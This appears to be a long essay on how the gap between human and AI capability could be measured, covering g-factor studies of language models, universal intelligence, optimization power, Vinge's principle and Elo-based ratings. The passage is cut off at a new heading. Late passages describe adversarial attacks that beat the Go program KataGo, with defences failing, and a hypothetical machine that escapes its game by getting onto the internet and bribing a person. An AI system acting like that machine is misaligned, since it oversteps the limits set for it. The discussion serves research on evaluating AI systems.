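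The forum post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* also rejects any one-dimensional scale for humans and AI, because a person with Gemini 2.5 Pro's mixture of abilities is hard to imagine. That Google model could write Python and speak dozens of languages, but it produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. One commenter replied that OpenAI's o3 got the word count right. Another expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case a single line would be good enough for the graph.

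A machine that beats a person at every task ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. Suppose mathematics and writing could each be measured on a ratio scale, and a person scores 10 on both while a machine scores 100 in mathematics and 11 in writing. The machine is ten times as able if only mathematics counts, and 1.1 times as able if only writing counts. A weighted average of the scores can give any ratio in between.

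The weight given to each ability matters less if abilities rise and fall together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying ability, *g*, to explain this. The blogger Scott Alexander relies on this pattern in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college admission test, have a correlation of 0.72, so one accounts for about half the variation in the other. That leaves room for brilliant writers who can't do maths, but it makes "intelligence" a useful summary, just as "strength" is useful because people with strong arms usually have strong legs. A reply, *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, objects that both parts of the SAT use language for their questions and answers, so the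 correlation may partly reflect the similarity of the tests.

### A general factor in AI models

Researchers can look for the same pattern in machines by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. The usual method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. In people, this sum, called the first component, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation.

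The share has been higher in language models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that it was 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor with a share of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports a single general factor, with some remaining correlation between benchmarks with similar content.

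Earlier studies gave less uniform results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two of them. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found that one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues, using only 29 models, found three separate factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These factors were also correlated, with a correlation of 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling and 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning.

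With few tests, the first component accounts for a large share of the variance almost automatically. For two tests with a correlation of 0.72, like the halves of the SAT, the share is 86%. So Krakauer's 90% does not show that AI models' abilities are more unified than people's.

Scores on different benchmarks also rise together over time because developers keep adding computing power and data, just as children's feet and vocabularies both grow with age. To account for this, Krakauer fitted each benchmark's trend over time and tested whether models that beat the trend on one benchmark also beat it on others. They did, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. This is good evidence that something general remains after removing the effect of time, although a model with more training than its contemporaries would also beat the trend on every benchmark.

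Krakauer argues that this general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for models from the next six months, and 64% for models from after September 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But Krakauer acknowledges that the last group's four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

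Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores. Most pairs of benchmarks were then negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialisation beneath the general ability. Most of that average is a mathematical result of the subtraction. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the general factor, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics was positively correlated with advanced science, and school mathematics with coding, so there seem to be at least two kinds of ability under the general one.

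If the general factor is real and strong, models can be ranked on a single line, but the line still has no natural unit. Krakauer set the weakest model in the sample, Llama 2 70B Chat, to 0 and the strongest, o1-preview, to 100, which puts GPT-4 at 58. A score of 0 on this scale does not mean that a model has no ability. Krakauer describes a model at 50 as halfway between the weakest and the strongest, which is true of the combined benchmark scores but true of ability only if each point on a benchmark stands for the same amount of ability.

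There is little reason to think that equal gains in a benchmark score reflect equal gains in ability. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard problems. A jump of 20 percentage points might mean that a model has become much better at mathematics, or that it has learned one trick that solves 60 similar problems. Even the order can be unclear. In December 2025, different problems seemed to be hard for two Gemini 3 models. One solved about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest, and the other solved about 60% and 5%. Combining many benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, may not fix this, because benchmarks resemble each other. By the post's guess, twenty that show the same trend might be worth about three independent ones.

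The factor studies also don't include humans. They show that language models differ from one another mostly along one dimension, but not that humans can be placed on it. Measuring the gap between humans and machines would require placing both on the same scale.

### Universal intelligence

Some theorists have started from a definition of intelligence that applies to any agent, human or not. The best known is the universal score of Legg and Hutter. In symbols, the score of an agent *π* is

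Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over every computable environment *μ*. An environment is anything that an agent can act in and that responds with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 3-bit program counts for 1/8 and one with a 5-bit program counts for 1/32.

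On this definition, an agent that never earns a reward scores zero, and one agent is twice as smart as another if its weighted total of rewards is twice as large. The weights add up to at most 1, so there is a highest possible score, and nothing can be twice as smart as an agent that already has more than half that score.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and the weights are uncomputable. Each weight depends on the shortest program for a job, and to be sure a program is the shortest, you have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those will still be running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which of them will ever stop. In 2011, Legg and the computer scientist Joel Veness estimated the score by running agents on a random sample of programs in a very simple programming language.

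Both the estimate and the definition depend on the language. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so a maze may take few bits to describe on one machine and many on another. The table gives an artificial example with two environments and two agents.

| Environment | Bits on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 3 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
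| Card game | 5 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On machine 1, agent A scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116, and agent B scores about 0.091. On machine 2, A scores 0.041 and B scores 0.128. So A is smarter when measured on machine 1, but B is about three times as smart as A when measured on machine 2.

The choice of machine can matter only so much, because anyone can write a translator that lets one machine run the other's programs, so no program's length changes by more than the length of the translator. But a 100-bit translator still allows the weights to change by a factor of 2^100. In an extreme case, a machine could have a one-bit program for a world that rewards an agent only if it behaves exactly like one favoured agent. The favoured agent would score at least 1/2, and a rival that earned nothing in that world would score at most 1/2. Simple machines avoid such extreme cases, but nobody has shown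 which simple machine is right.

### Optimization power

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes scoring an agent by the outcome it achieves in one case. The method requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and a way of counting them. The number of outcomes at least as good as the one the agent got, divided by the number of all outcomes, is the probability that a random pick would do at least as well. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability. An outcome that a random pick would match or beat 1 time in 1,024 scores 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024, and one that it would match or beat 1 time in a million scores about 20.

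A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and only one of them is solved, so solving it takes about 65 bits. You can work this out without being able to solve the cube, because anyone can see whether each face is a single colour. The observer has to be able to rank the outcomes, but not to make the choices that lead to them. This counts against the third step of the argument, that an observer must judge the gap from the machine's choices.

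Yudkowsky contrasted this with how people usually judge how impressive a solution is. They measure from their own level, so solutions that come easily to humans seem worth nothing, even if a chimpanzee would never find them. He thought this was one reason people kept saying AI had made no progress.

The number of bits still depends on what the observer counts as a random pick. A sentence of ten five-letter words is worth 235 bits if a random pick means typing 50 random letters, because the chance of getting the sentence that way is one in 26^50. It is worth 133 bits if a random pick means drawing ten words from a list of 10,000. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, allows for this with a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. The number for the same achievement changes with the default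 chosen.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post raised another problem, which is that the measure ignores how the agent got the result. A four-digit bicycle lock has 10,000 codes, so opening it takes 13.3 bits. A thief gets the same 13.3 bits whether he works out the code from scratches on the dials, tries all the codes or bribes the owner. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in a single domain. He defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which includes both the resources an agent uses and the range of things it can do, and so raises the problem of how to weigh the two against each other. He also said that for most real problems nobody will be able to calculate the bits exactly.

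The observer may not know what the agent wants. An irregular sequence of 30 coin flips counts as 30 bits of optimization only if the agent wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky argued that the observer has to infer the goal from some of the evidence and then test whether it predicts the rest.

Even with a known goal, the score has a ceiling. A child who has memorised a method for the Rubik's cube and a machine that finds the shortest solution both get 65 bits. To tell them apart, the observer has to rank the outcomes more finely, for instance by counting the moves, which even a novice can do. But an observer who can't tell which of two peace treaties will last longer has to rank them equally, so the machine that wrote the better one gets no extra bits.

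## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

Chess, like the Rubik's cube, is an exception to the argument's assumption that an observer must judge the gap from the machine's choices. Observers can recognise a solved cube without judging the turns, and a chess fan can be sure who will win before the game starts without being able to name one move the winner will play.

### If you could predict every move

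In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined playing chess against a stronger opponent whose every move he could predict. He would then play at least as well as the opponent, because in any position he could play the move he expected from the opponent. He would even have to be the better player, since he would also predict the opponent's mistakes.

Yudkowsky also wrote much of the AI material on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes the argument, stating that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Vinge had run into the problem as a novelist. He wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither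 can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Law* states that a fictional character cannot be much smarter than the author. Authors can write a character who is merely faster than they are by spending a week on a reply that the character gives in a second, but extra time doesn't help with a plan they would never think of.

Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) presents the same idea as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

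The proof assumes that the person makes the predictions with his own mind. If a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, anyone with a second copy can predict all its moves without getting any better at chess. For this reason, Arbital limits the principle to predictions made without a machine's help. One reader objected that a person could still work through the program's calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, examined about 200 million positions a second. A person working through one position a minute without a break would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. Vinge's principle is therefore about observers with limited time. Even after finishing the calculations, the person might not understand why the move was good.

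### Less sure of the move, more sure of the win

Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they made it better at chess than they were. They still knew that it chose moves by searching through possible continuations for the one with the best prospects. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes them as having a well-justified but abstract belief that the program was "trying to win" and reasoning effectively to that end.

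Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names and defines this state of mind. As a program becomes more intelligent, the observer becomes less confident of predicting its exact actions and more confident of the final outcome. The entry rejects the view that people are "epistemically helpless" about minds smarter than their own. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea to Stockfish 17 in the supplement to their 2025 book, on the page *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They then extend it to AIs that act in the world, expecting smarter systems to be harder to predict step by step but more certain to reach the outcomes they steer toward.

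An observer usually also knows something about the moves. Yudkowsky, who played about two games of chess a year, could guess that Kasparov would not let him checkmate on the next move. He was less sure that Kasparov would keep his queen safe, since there might be a reason to sacrifice it that Yudkowsky had not seen. In a position with 37 legal moves, he could also give each move a probability of 1 in 37. Those probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, because Kasparov would play exactly one of the 37, but useless for predicting which one.

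Suppose a computer picks its moves at random, using the probabilities that Yudkowsky would assign to Kasparov's moves. On every turn, he would make the same prediction for the computer as for Kasparov. Yet he would lose badly to Kasparov and easily beat the computer, because he would always play the best move he saw, while the computer would play it only some of the time.

The same predictions can lead to opposite results. Suppose that on each turn the observer puts a total of 5% on moves that look to him like terrible blunders. Over 40 turns, the random computer has a 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%, chance of playing at least one of them. The observer doesn't believe that Kasparov blunders in 87% of his games. His 5% allows for the possibility that an apparent blunder is a good move he has failed to understand. Such a move is probably good if Kasparov plays it, but probably as bad as it looks if the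 random computer does.

An unexpected move by Kasparov should therefore make the observer expect to lose sooner, whereas one by the random computer should make him expect to win sooner. Arbital derives this from the way Deep Blue chose its moves. The program played the move it estimated gave it the best chance of winning. If it rejected the move the observer preferred, its choice was probably better than he had realised.

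Predicting the result is separate from predicting the moves only for observers who cannot calculate everything. A mind with unlimited computing power could work out every game that might follow from its predictions of the moves, and so how likely each result was. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of how agents can reason about a world that contains them, starts from the fact that any such agent must use a model small enough to fit inside that world. No real observer can therefore represent everything a stronger player might do.

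*Belief in Intelligence* (2008), by Yudkowsky, develops the same idea, which some readers thought was nothing special. One pointed out that nobody can calculate the path of a ball in a pinball machine, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another commenter answered that the cases differ, because someone who knew the odds of every bounce could work out where the ball would end up, while the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not show that he would win.

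Vingean uncertainty is a consequence of facing a stronger player, but an observer who can predict results and not steps still needs other evidence that the other party is stronger. If you set a thermostat to 20 degrees, you know how warm the room will be tonight but not when the heating will switch on, because you don't know how cold it will get outside. Nobody would conclude from this that the thermostat is smarter than you. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving. The friend knows the streets, and need not be any smarter than his passenger.

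### Measuring the gap by surprise

Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount an agent surprises a predictor is proportional to the difference in their intelligence. If that were right, observers could measure the gap by recording how often a machine surprised them.

One problem is that weak players can be surprising too. Arbital calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when an observer cannot effectively imagine or search the options open to it. Vinge's principle implies that a stronger agent in a complicated domain will be uncontainable. But *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a weaker agent can be as well, if it searches among possibilities that humans find hard to handle. A program worse than its programmer overall may still find a bizarre trick in a video game that the programmer never considered, and the article suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms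 are of this kind.

Surprise also reaches a maximum. By one common measure, an event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits. A complete beginner who assigns 1 in 37 to each of 37 legal moves gets 5.2 bits of surprise from any move, whether a child, a grandmaster or Stockfish plays it. Even an observer who knows a little chess is soon equally surprised by all strong players. Yudkowsky compared Kasparov with an ordinary grandmaster he called Mr. G. He could only look for the best move with his own meagre knowledge, so in any position he would predict the same move for both, and he could not tell from his surprise which of them was better. Yampolskiy's rule may work when the gap is small enough that the observer can still predict many of the moves, but not when it is large.

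Arbital also describes a stronger form of uncontainability, in which the agent's strategies use facts the observer doesn't know, so he would not recognise the strategies as good even if he saw them in advance. People in the 11th century would have understood that running cool river water over surfaces near a house cools the house. They would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a better solution without an explanation or a demonstration.

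### Errors the observer cannot predict

Yudkowsky uses a different concept, efficiency, to describe what an observer can expect of an agent at least as good as the observer. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict. An agent is epistemically efficient if the observer cannot predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of.

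An efficient agent can still be wrong. Even a superintelligence might not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if people had good reason to think its estimate would be 10% too high, the machine could use the same reasoning to correct it.

The analogy is with share prices. The prices of large companies are sometimes badly wrong, and they can fall sharply when investors find out, but anyone who claims they can repeatedly predict 10% changes over a month is almost certainly mistaken. If your uncle boasts that he made a lot of money by predicting a rise in General Motors shares, he was probably lucky. Arbital recommends at least as much scepticism towards anyone who claims they can improve on an efficient machine's estimates.

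The market analogy works less well for strategies, because a market produces prices and cannot design a nuclear reactor. For strategies, Arbital uses the example of a chess program and an ordinary player. The program will not make any mistake that the player can recognize as one. If it makes a move he didn't expect, he should conclude that the move is better than it looks or that the one he expected was worse than he thought.

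An observer who assumes that a machine is efficient cannot predict its choice, but he can rule some choices out. If someone says that a machine built to maximise the number of paperclips will follow a certain plan, and you can think of a plan that would yield more, you should expect the machine not to follow the first plan. If it does, you missed either a flaw in your plan or advantages of its plan. One commenter on the entry objected that few arguments about superintelligence need such a strong assumption, because the systems people usually discuss are smarter than humans in some ways and not in others.

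A machine can be far stronger than every human without being efficient relative to them. For a long time, chess programs beat everyone but sometimes played moves that a grandmaster could see were wrong. In the comments on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, one commenter mentions fortresses, positions in which the side with fewer pieces cannot be broken down, and composed puzzles a couple of hundred moves deep. Humans can solve such a puzzle because every move is forced, while the program gets lost in the number of possible lines. When another participant mentions recent progress, the commenter agrees that the fortress problem could probably be fixed, but thinks it comes from a deeper flaw, that programs evaluate a position piece by piece while humans see it as a whole. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* estimates that human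 advice stopped improving chess programs around 2016, when teams of humans and programs began to lose to programs playing alone, but marks the estimate as needing a citation.

An agent can also be efficient without being stronger. Two people who play tic-tac-toe perfectly are efficient relative to each other, because neither can find a better move than the other plays. So an observer who finds no errors can conclude that the agent is at least as good as he is. If he finds an error he can predict repeatedly, he has shown that the agent is not efficient, but he may not be the better player.

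### What the prediction needs

Yudkowsky could predict that he would reach the airport because he knew that his friend wanted him to catch the flight, planned well enough and knew the city. To make the same kind of prediction about a chess player or a machine, an observer must know its goal and have earlier evidence of its strength. The observer must also know the rules and be able to recognise the result, and the player must be unable to escape the rules.

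If a grandmaster let a child win to encourage the child, anyone who predicted the result from his strength would be wrong. A spectator who didn't know his intention would wrongly think him weak. A win against a serious opponent is good evidence of ability, but a loss is evidence of weakness only if the player was trying to win. Deep Blue's programmers knew it was trying to win because they had written the procedure by which it chose its moves. Developers train today's language models on data and don't write out the models' aims in this way, so they have to infer much more from behaviour.

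An observer can sometimes tell that another party is capable without knowing its goal. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. They can guess that its metal pipes are meant to keep their shape and its superconducting cables to carry electricity efficiently, even if they have no idea what the electricity is for. Almost any large project needs energy, so efficient cables are a sign of good design whatever the purpose. If the cables were also better than anything human engineers could make, people would know that the builders were ahead of them in at least this field, but they could not predict what the machine would eventually do.

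People can know a machine's goal and still find it hard to recognise the result. Checkmate and a cool room are easy to recognise, so the 11th-century householder who cannot judge a sketch of an air conditioner could judge the machine by switching it on. Yampolskiy gives the contrasting case of a system whose goal people know only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. An observer could be certain that a strong enough machine would achieve this goal and still be unable to check whether it had, because he would not know what success looked like.

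The need for known rules is clearest in tic-tac-toe, where Vinge's principle does not apply. With perfect play, every game is a draw. If your opponent starts in a corner, your only safe reply is the centre, so anyone who has learned the game knows what the best possible player will do. In other positions several moves are equally safe, and an observer can list them all even if he doesn't know which one the player will choose. A superintelligence would have no better moves than a careful ten-year-old, and as Arbital's *Superintelligent* points out, it could not win.

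This holds only if the game is limited to marks on a grid. Arbital describes a machine that learns to use its own circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the other player in the face. The player had not listed that as a possible move, and in the real world nobody has a complete list. People in the 10th century who tried to predict the limits of 20th-century technology would have set them far too low.

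Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that the laws of physics rule out some futures, so even a world dominated by AI would be partly predictable. Bostrom went further and predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. These predictions describe what any very capable agent would do or could not do, and they are much vaguer than "Kasparov will win".

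Earlier evidence of strength matters most, because without it the observer cannot interpret a surprising move. Imagine that a stranger in a park, whom you gave a 10% chance of being a master, makes a move that looks terrible. If masters play such moves 1 time in 100 and ordinary players 1 time in 20, the chance that he is a master falls to about 2%. The same move from Kasparov would have worried you, since you knew his record. Yudkowsky wrote that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. That confidence has a limit. If Kasparov gave away a piece on every turn, his opponent would eventually wonder whether he was ill, or whether it was really Kasparov.

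### Why the size stays hidden

An observer can thus establish from wins alone that a machine is stronger than he is in a domain such as chess, even if he understands none of its moves. He can also use them to predict future results with confidence. This refutes the step that limits him to judging choices, at least where the conditions hold, but he learns little from wins about how much stronger the machine is.

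Yudkowsky came close to proposing a measure when he wrote that the probability he puts on Kasparov beating Mr. G reflects how much better he thinks Kasparov is. That probability depends on both the size of the gap and how much the observer knows. If you put 75% on Kasparov winning, you might know from many games that he wins three times in four. Or you might be sure that one player always beats the other, but only 75% sure that Kasparov is the better one. The probability is the same in both cases, but the gap is much larger in the second.

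With enough evidence the observer can remove this ambiguity, but the probability then approaches its maximum, as it does for a club player who loses every game to both the grandmaster and the world champion. Arbital's list of ability levels has the same limit. A machine that always wins is labeled superhuman, so two such machines get the same label even if one would easily beat the other.

For this reason Arbital adds another level, strongly superhuman, for machines that can win even from a much worse starting position. You can only rule out a machine reaching this level if you know the best possible performance in the domain. People know it for tic-tac-toe, and computers have played perfect checkers since 2007, but nobody knows it for chess or Go.

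Go players have tried to estimate how far they are from perfect play. In Go, the weaker side can start with extra stones on the board, and the number of stones needed for an even game measures the difference in strength. According to a 2017 remark that Arbital quotes, the masters had believed they were one or two stones weaker than God. After playing DeepMind's program AlphaGo, they thought the gap was about three or four. Stones were a suitable unit, but the masters revised their estimate only after facing a stronger player. To measure a gap in strength from results, an observer needs contests that the stronger side sometimes loses, either because it gives a handicap or because it plays opponents of intermediate strength.

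## Estimating the gap from wins and losses

Chess ratings depend only on game results, so a club player can calculate a number for the gap between himself and a grandmaster without understanding the moves. The meaning of that number depends on the formula that turns results into ratings and on whether the results contain enough information to determine the gap.

### From odds to Elo points

The formula goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published the idea in 1929. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, and it usually carries their names. The Bradley–Terry model gives every player a strength, which is a positive number. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

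P(A beats B) = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins three games in four. Only the ratio *a*/*b* matters, because doubling everybody's strength changes none of the predictions. This ratio is the odds, the number of games A wins for each one he loses.

Odds multiply along a chain of players. If A beats B ten times for every loss, and B does the same to C, the model predicts that A will beat C a hundred times for every loss. Ratings are easier to use if they add up instead, so the Elo scale takes logarithms. It sets a player's rating to 400 × log₁₀(strength), plus a constant that is the same for everyone. A difference of *d* points between A and B then means that *a*/*b* = 10^(*d*/400). Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley–Terry formula by *a* gives

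P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + *b*/*a*) = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The time-odds results for Stockfish and Dragon use this formula. The physicist Arpad Elo, whose system the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960, used a bell curve instead, but the two versions differ noticeably only for large gaps.

| Rating gap | Wins per loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 316 | 99.7% |
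| 2,000 | 100,000 | 99.999% |

Under this model, "twice as strong" means two wins for each loss, or a gap of 120 points. But the size of the gap depends on the contest. Suppose two players are 200 points apart, and the organisers decide to count only best-of-three matches. The stronger player wins 76% of the games but about 85% of the matches, which corresponds to a gap of 308 points, even though neither player has improved. More luck in the game would shrink the gap.

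The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects to reading such numbers as amounts of ability. If your chance of outscoring someone on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, your odds grow by the same factor each time, but you have not gained two equal units of mathematical ability. The objection seems right. An Elo gap measures how reliably one player beats another under given rules, which is much narrower than how much smarter he is, but it is still a number that an observer can get without understanding the moves.

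### When the weaker side never wins

If a club player loses every game, the formula can't estimate the gap, because the odds against him are some number divided by zero.

A player who has lost 100 games in a row can still estimate the smallest plausible gap. If his chance of winning each game was *p*, the probability of losing all 100 was (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.95%. With any higher chance of winning, such a run would be less than 5% likely. A 2.95% chance means odds of about 33 to 1 against him, which correspond to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(33), or about 607 Elo points. So he can say with 95% confidence that the gap is at least about 600 points.

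| Straight losses | Gap is at least about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 180 |
| 100 | 610 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 | 1,410 |

If a player loses every game, playing ten times as many raises the minimum estimate of the gap by about 400 points. To show in this way that the gap is at least 2,000 points, the player would have to lose about 300,000 games in a row.

His losses set no upper limit on the gap. If the gap were 1,000 points, he would have a 73% chance of losing all 100 games. At 2,000 points the chance would be 99.9%, and at 10,000 points it would be even closer to 100%. Because a larger gap always makes his results more probable, the gap that fits the data best is infinite.

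Organisations that need to rate a player who wins every game have to choose an arbitrary number. The International Chess Federation, for example, calculates a tournament performance rating for a perfect score by adding 800 points to the opponents' average rating. A master who wins every game against opponents rated 1,500 therefore gets 2,300, and so would Stockfish.

### A ladder of players

An observer can estimate a large gap by adding players of intermediate strength. Suppose four such players divide the gap between a beginner and a machine into five steps of 400 rating points each. On each step the weaker player scores about 9%, so a hundred games will usually include several upsets, and the observer can estimate the gap on that step from the score. Adding the five estimates gives a total gap of about 2,000 points.

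With 100 games on each step, the standard error is about 60 points per step and about 135 for the whole ladder. After 500 games in total, the observer knows the gap to within roughly 270 points either way. If the beginner had played the machine 500 times instead, there would have been only a 0.5% chance of even one upset, and 500 losses would show only that the gap is at least 890 points. Steps of about 400 points also need close to the fewest games for a given precision. Steps half or twice that size need about twice as many.

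In 2017 DeepMind reported that a version of its Go program AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training, had beaten the program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. That result alone shows a gap of at least about 600 points. A version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger program than the one that beat Lee, by 89 games to 11. DeepMind ran a tournament that included these programs and several older ones, and rated the 40-day version at 5,185, Master at 4,858 and the program that beat Lee at 3,739. The gap between the 40-day version and the program that beat Lee is 1,446 points, or about one upset in 4,100 games, and DeepMind could estimate it without playing that many games.

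The ladder avoids almost all of the observer's limits. He has to recognise a win and find players for the steps, but he doesn't need to be on any step above the first. If no suitable players exist, he can make them by giving a strong program less time or having it play a random move now and then.

### What the ladder assumes

Adding up the steps is valid only if the odds multiply from step to step. An observer can test this by having players two steps apart meet directly. If each step is 400 points, the weaker player should score about 1%, and a much higher score would mean that the sum overstates the gap. There is some evidence of this among people. The statistician Jeff Sonas analysed more than a million rated chess games and found that favourites scored somewhat less than the official tables predicted. Similarly, a new version of a chess program usually gains more points against its predecessor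 than against unrelated programs. These small errors accumulate, so if each 400-point step is really a gap of 360, five steps add up to 2,000 points when the true gap is 1,800.

The players also have to belong to one pool. Their results determine only the differences between their ratings, because adding the same number to every rating changes none of the Elo formula's predictions. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, in 2014, and lists that rate programs against one another put Stockfish above 3,600. The gap of more than 700 points is meaningless unless something connects the two lists, and very little does, because programs now rarely play serious matches against people. One of the last important matches was in 2006, when the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz. An observer could get a better figure by having humans play weakened programs that also have ratings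 on the machines' list.

Draws also make the gap harder to estimate. Elo counts a draw as half a win, so 20 wins and 80 draws give the same 60% score as 40 wins, 40 draws and 20 losses, and the same gap of 70 points, although the first player never lost. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, a program that draws nine of ten games against a perfect opponent and loses the other trails it by only 35 points. Large improvements in analysis would therefore produce only small rating gains for programs that are already close to perfect. The perfect player might not even have the highest rating. If it treats all drawn lines as equally good, it has no reason to set traps, so a slightly imperfect program that does set them could win more often against weak opponents.

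Testers get more decisive games by starting from unbalanced openings and having each program play both sides. This widens the gap between the same two programs by an amount that depends on which openings the testers pick. As with the best-of-three matches, the size of the gap partly reflects how the contest is set up.

### Pieces and stones

A handicap lets an observer measure a large gap without building a ladder of intermediate players. The stronger side gives up something at the start, and the observer increases the handicap until the results are even. The weaker side can get extra thinking time, known as time odds, or, in chess, the stronger side can start with fewer pieces.

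In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 in six games that Komodo began without one of its knights. That result seems to put the gap at less than a knight, but ordinary chess programs are poorly suited to starting a piece down. They assume that the opponent will find the best reply, so every line looks bad and they have no good way of choosing the one most likely to confuse a human. The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero have since trained versions for games that begin with a piece missing. These have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, and good club players after starting without a queen. The gap measured in pieces grew partly because the new versions had learned to exploit human mistakes, which they would not have needed to do in a normal game, and partly because fast games gave people less time to avoid traps.

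A knight handicap also corresponds to a small Elo gap among beginners and a very large one among experts. When two beginners leave pieces undefended every few moves, starting one of them without a knight will hardly affect the result, while a grandmaster with an extra knight will almost always beat another grandmaster.

Go players use handicap stones in much the same way, and amateur ranks are based on them. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, two extra stones and beat him. This supports what Go masters admitted after AlphaGo, that they were further from perfect play than they had believed. But stones do not convert into Elo points at a constant rate either. In the European Go Federation's formula, a difference of one rank predicts a more lopsided result between strong players than between weak ones. Go therefore has two reasonable measures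 of the gap, which rank players in the same order but differ on which gaps are bigger, as Hutter's two scales for chess programs did.

### Amateurs who beat a superhuman program

Wins and losses failed much more badly as a measure of strength in 2022, when researchers including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any professional. Ordinary amateurs could easily beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings well above human level.

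Amateurs beat the specialised opponent, which beat KataGo, which beat everybody else, including amateurs. No set of ratings can describe these results, because adding up the rating differences around the circle would put each player hundreds of points above their own rating.

People could use the weakness too. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the specialised opponent's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. Taken literally, that score puts him about 460 points above the program. KataGo's developers responded by training it on the kind of position that had caused it trouble. In 2024 the researchers tested this defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of the defences stopped the known attack, but all three lost to new attackers trained against them.

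Before 2022, an observer with thousands of KataGo's games against humans would have given an amateur next to no chance, and would have been right about amateurs who played as amateurs usually do. A rating predicts results against opponents like those already in the pool, and it can be very wrong for an opponent who has looked for a weakness. KataGo is still stronger than every human at Go as people normally play it, but it is the weaker player against a human who knows how to exploit its weakness, so the gap between humans and KataGo has at least two values, with opposite signs.

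### Questions as opponents

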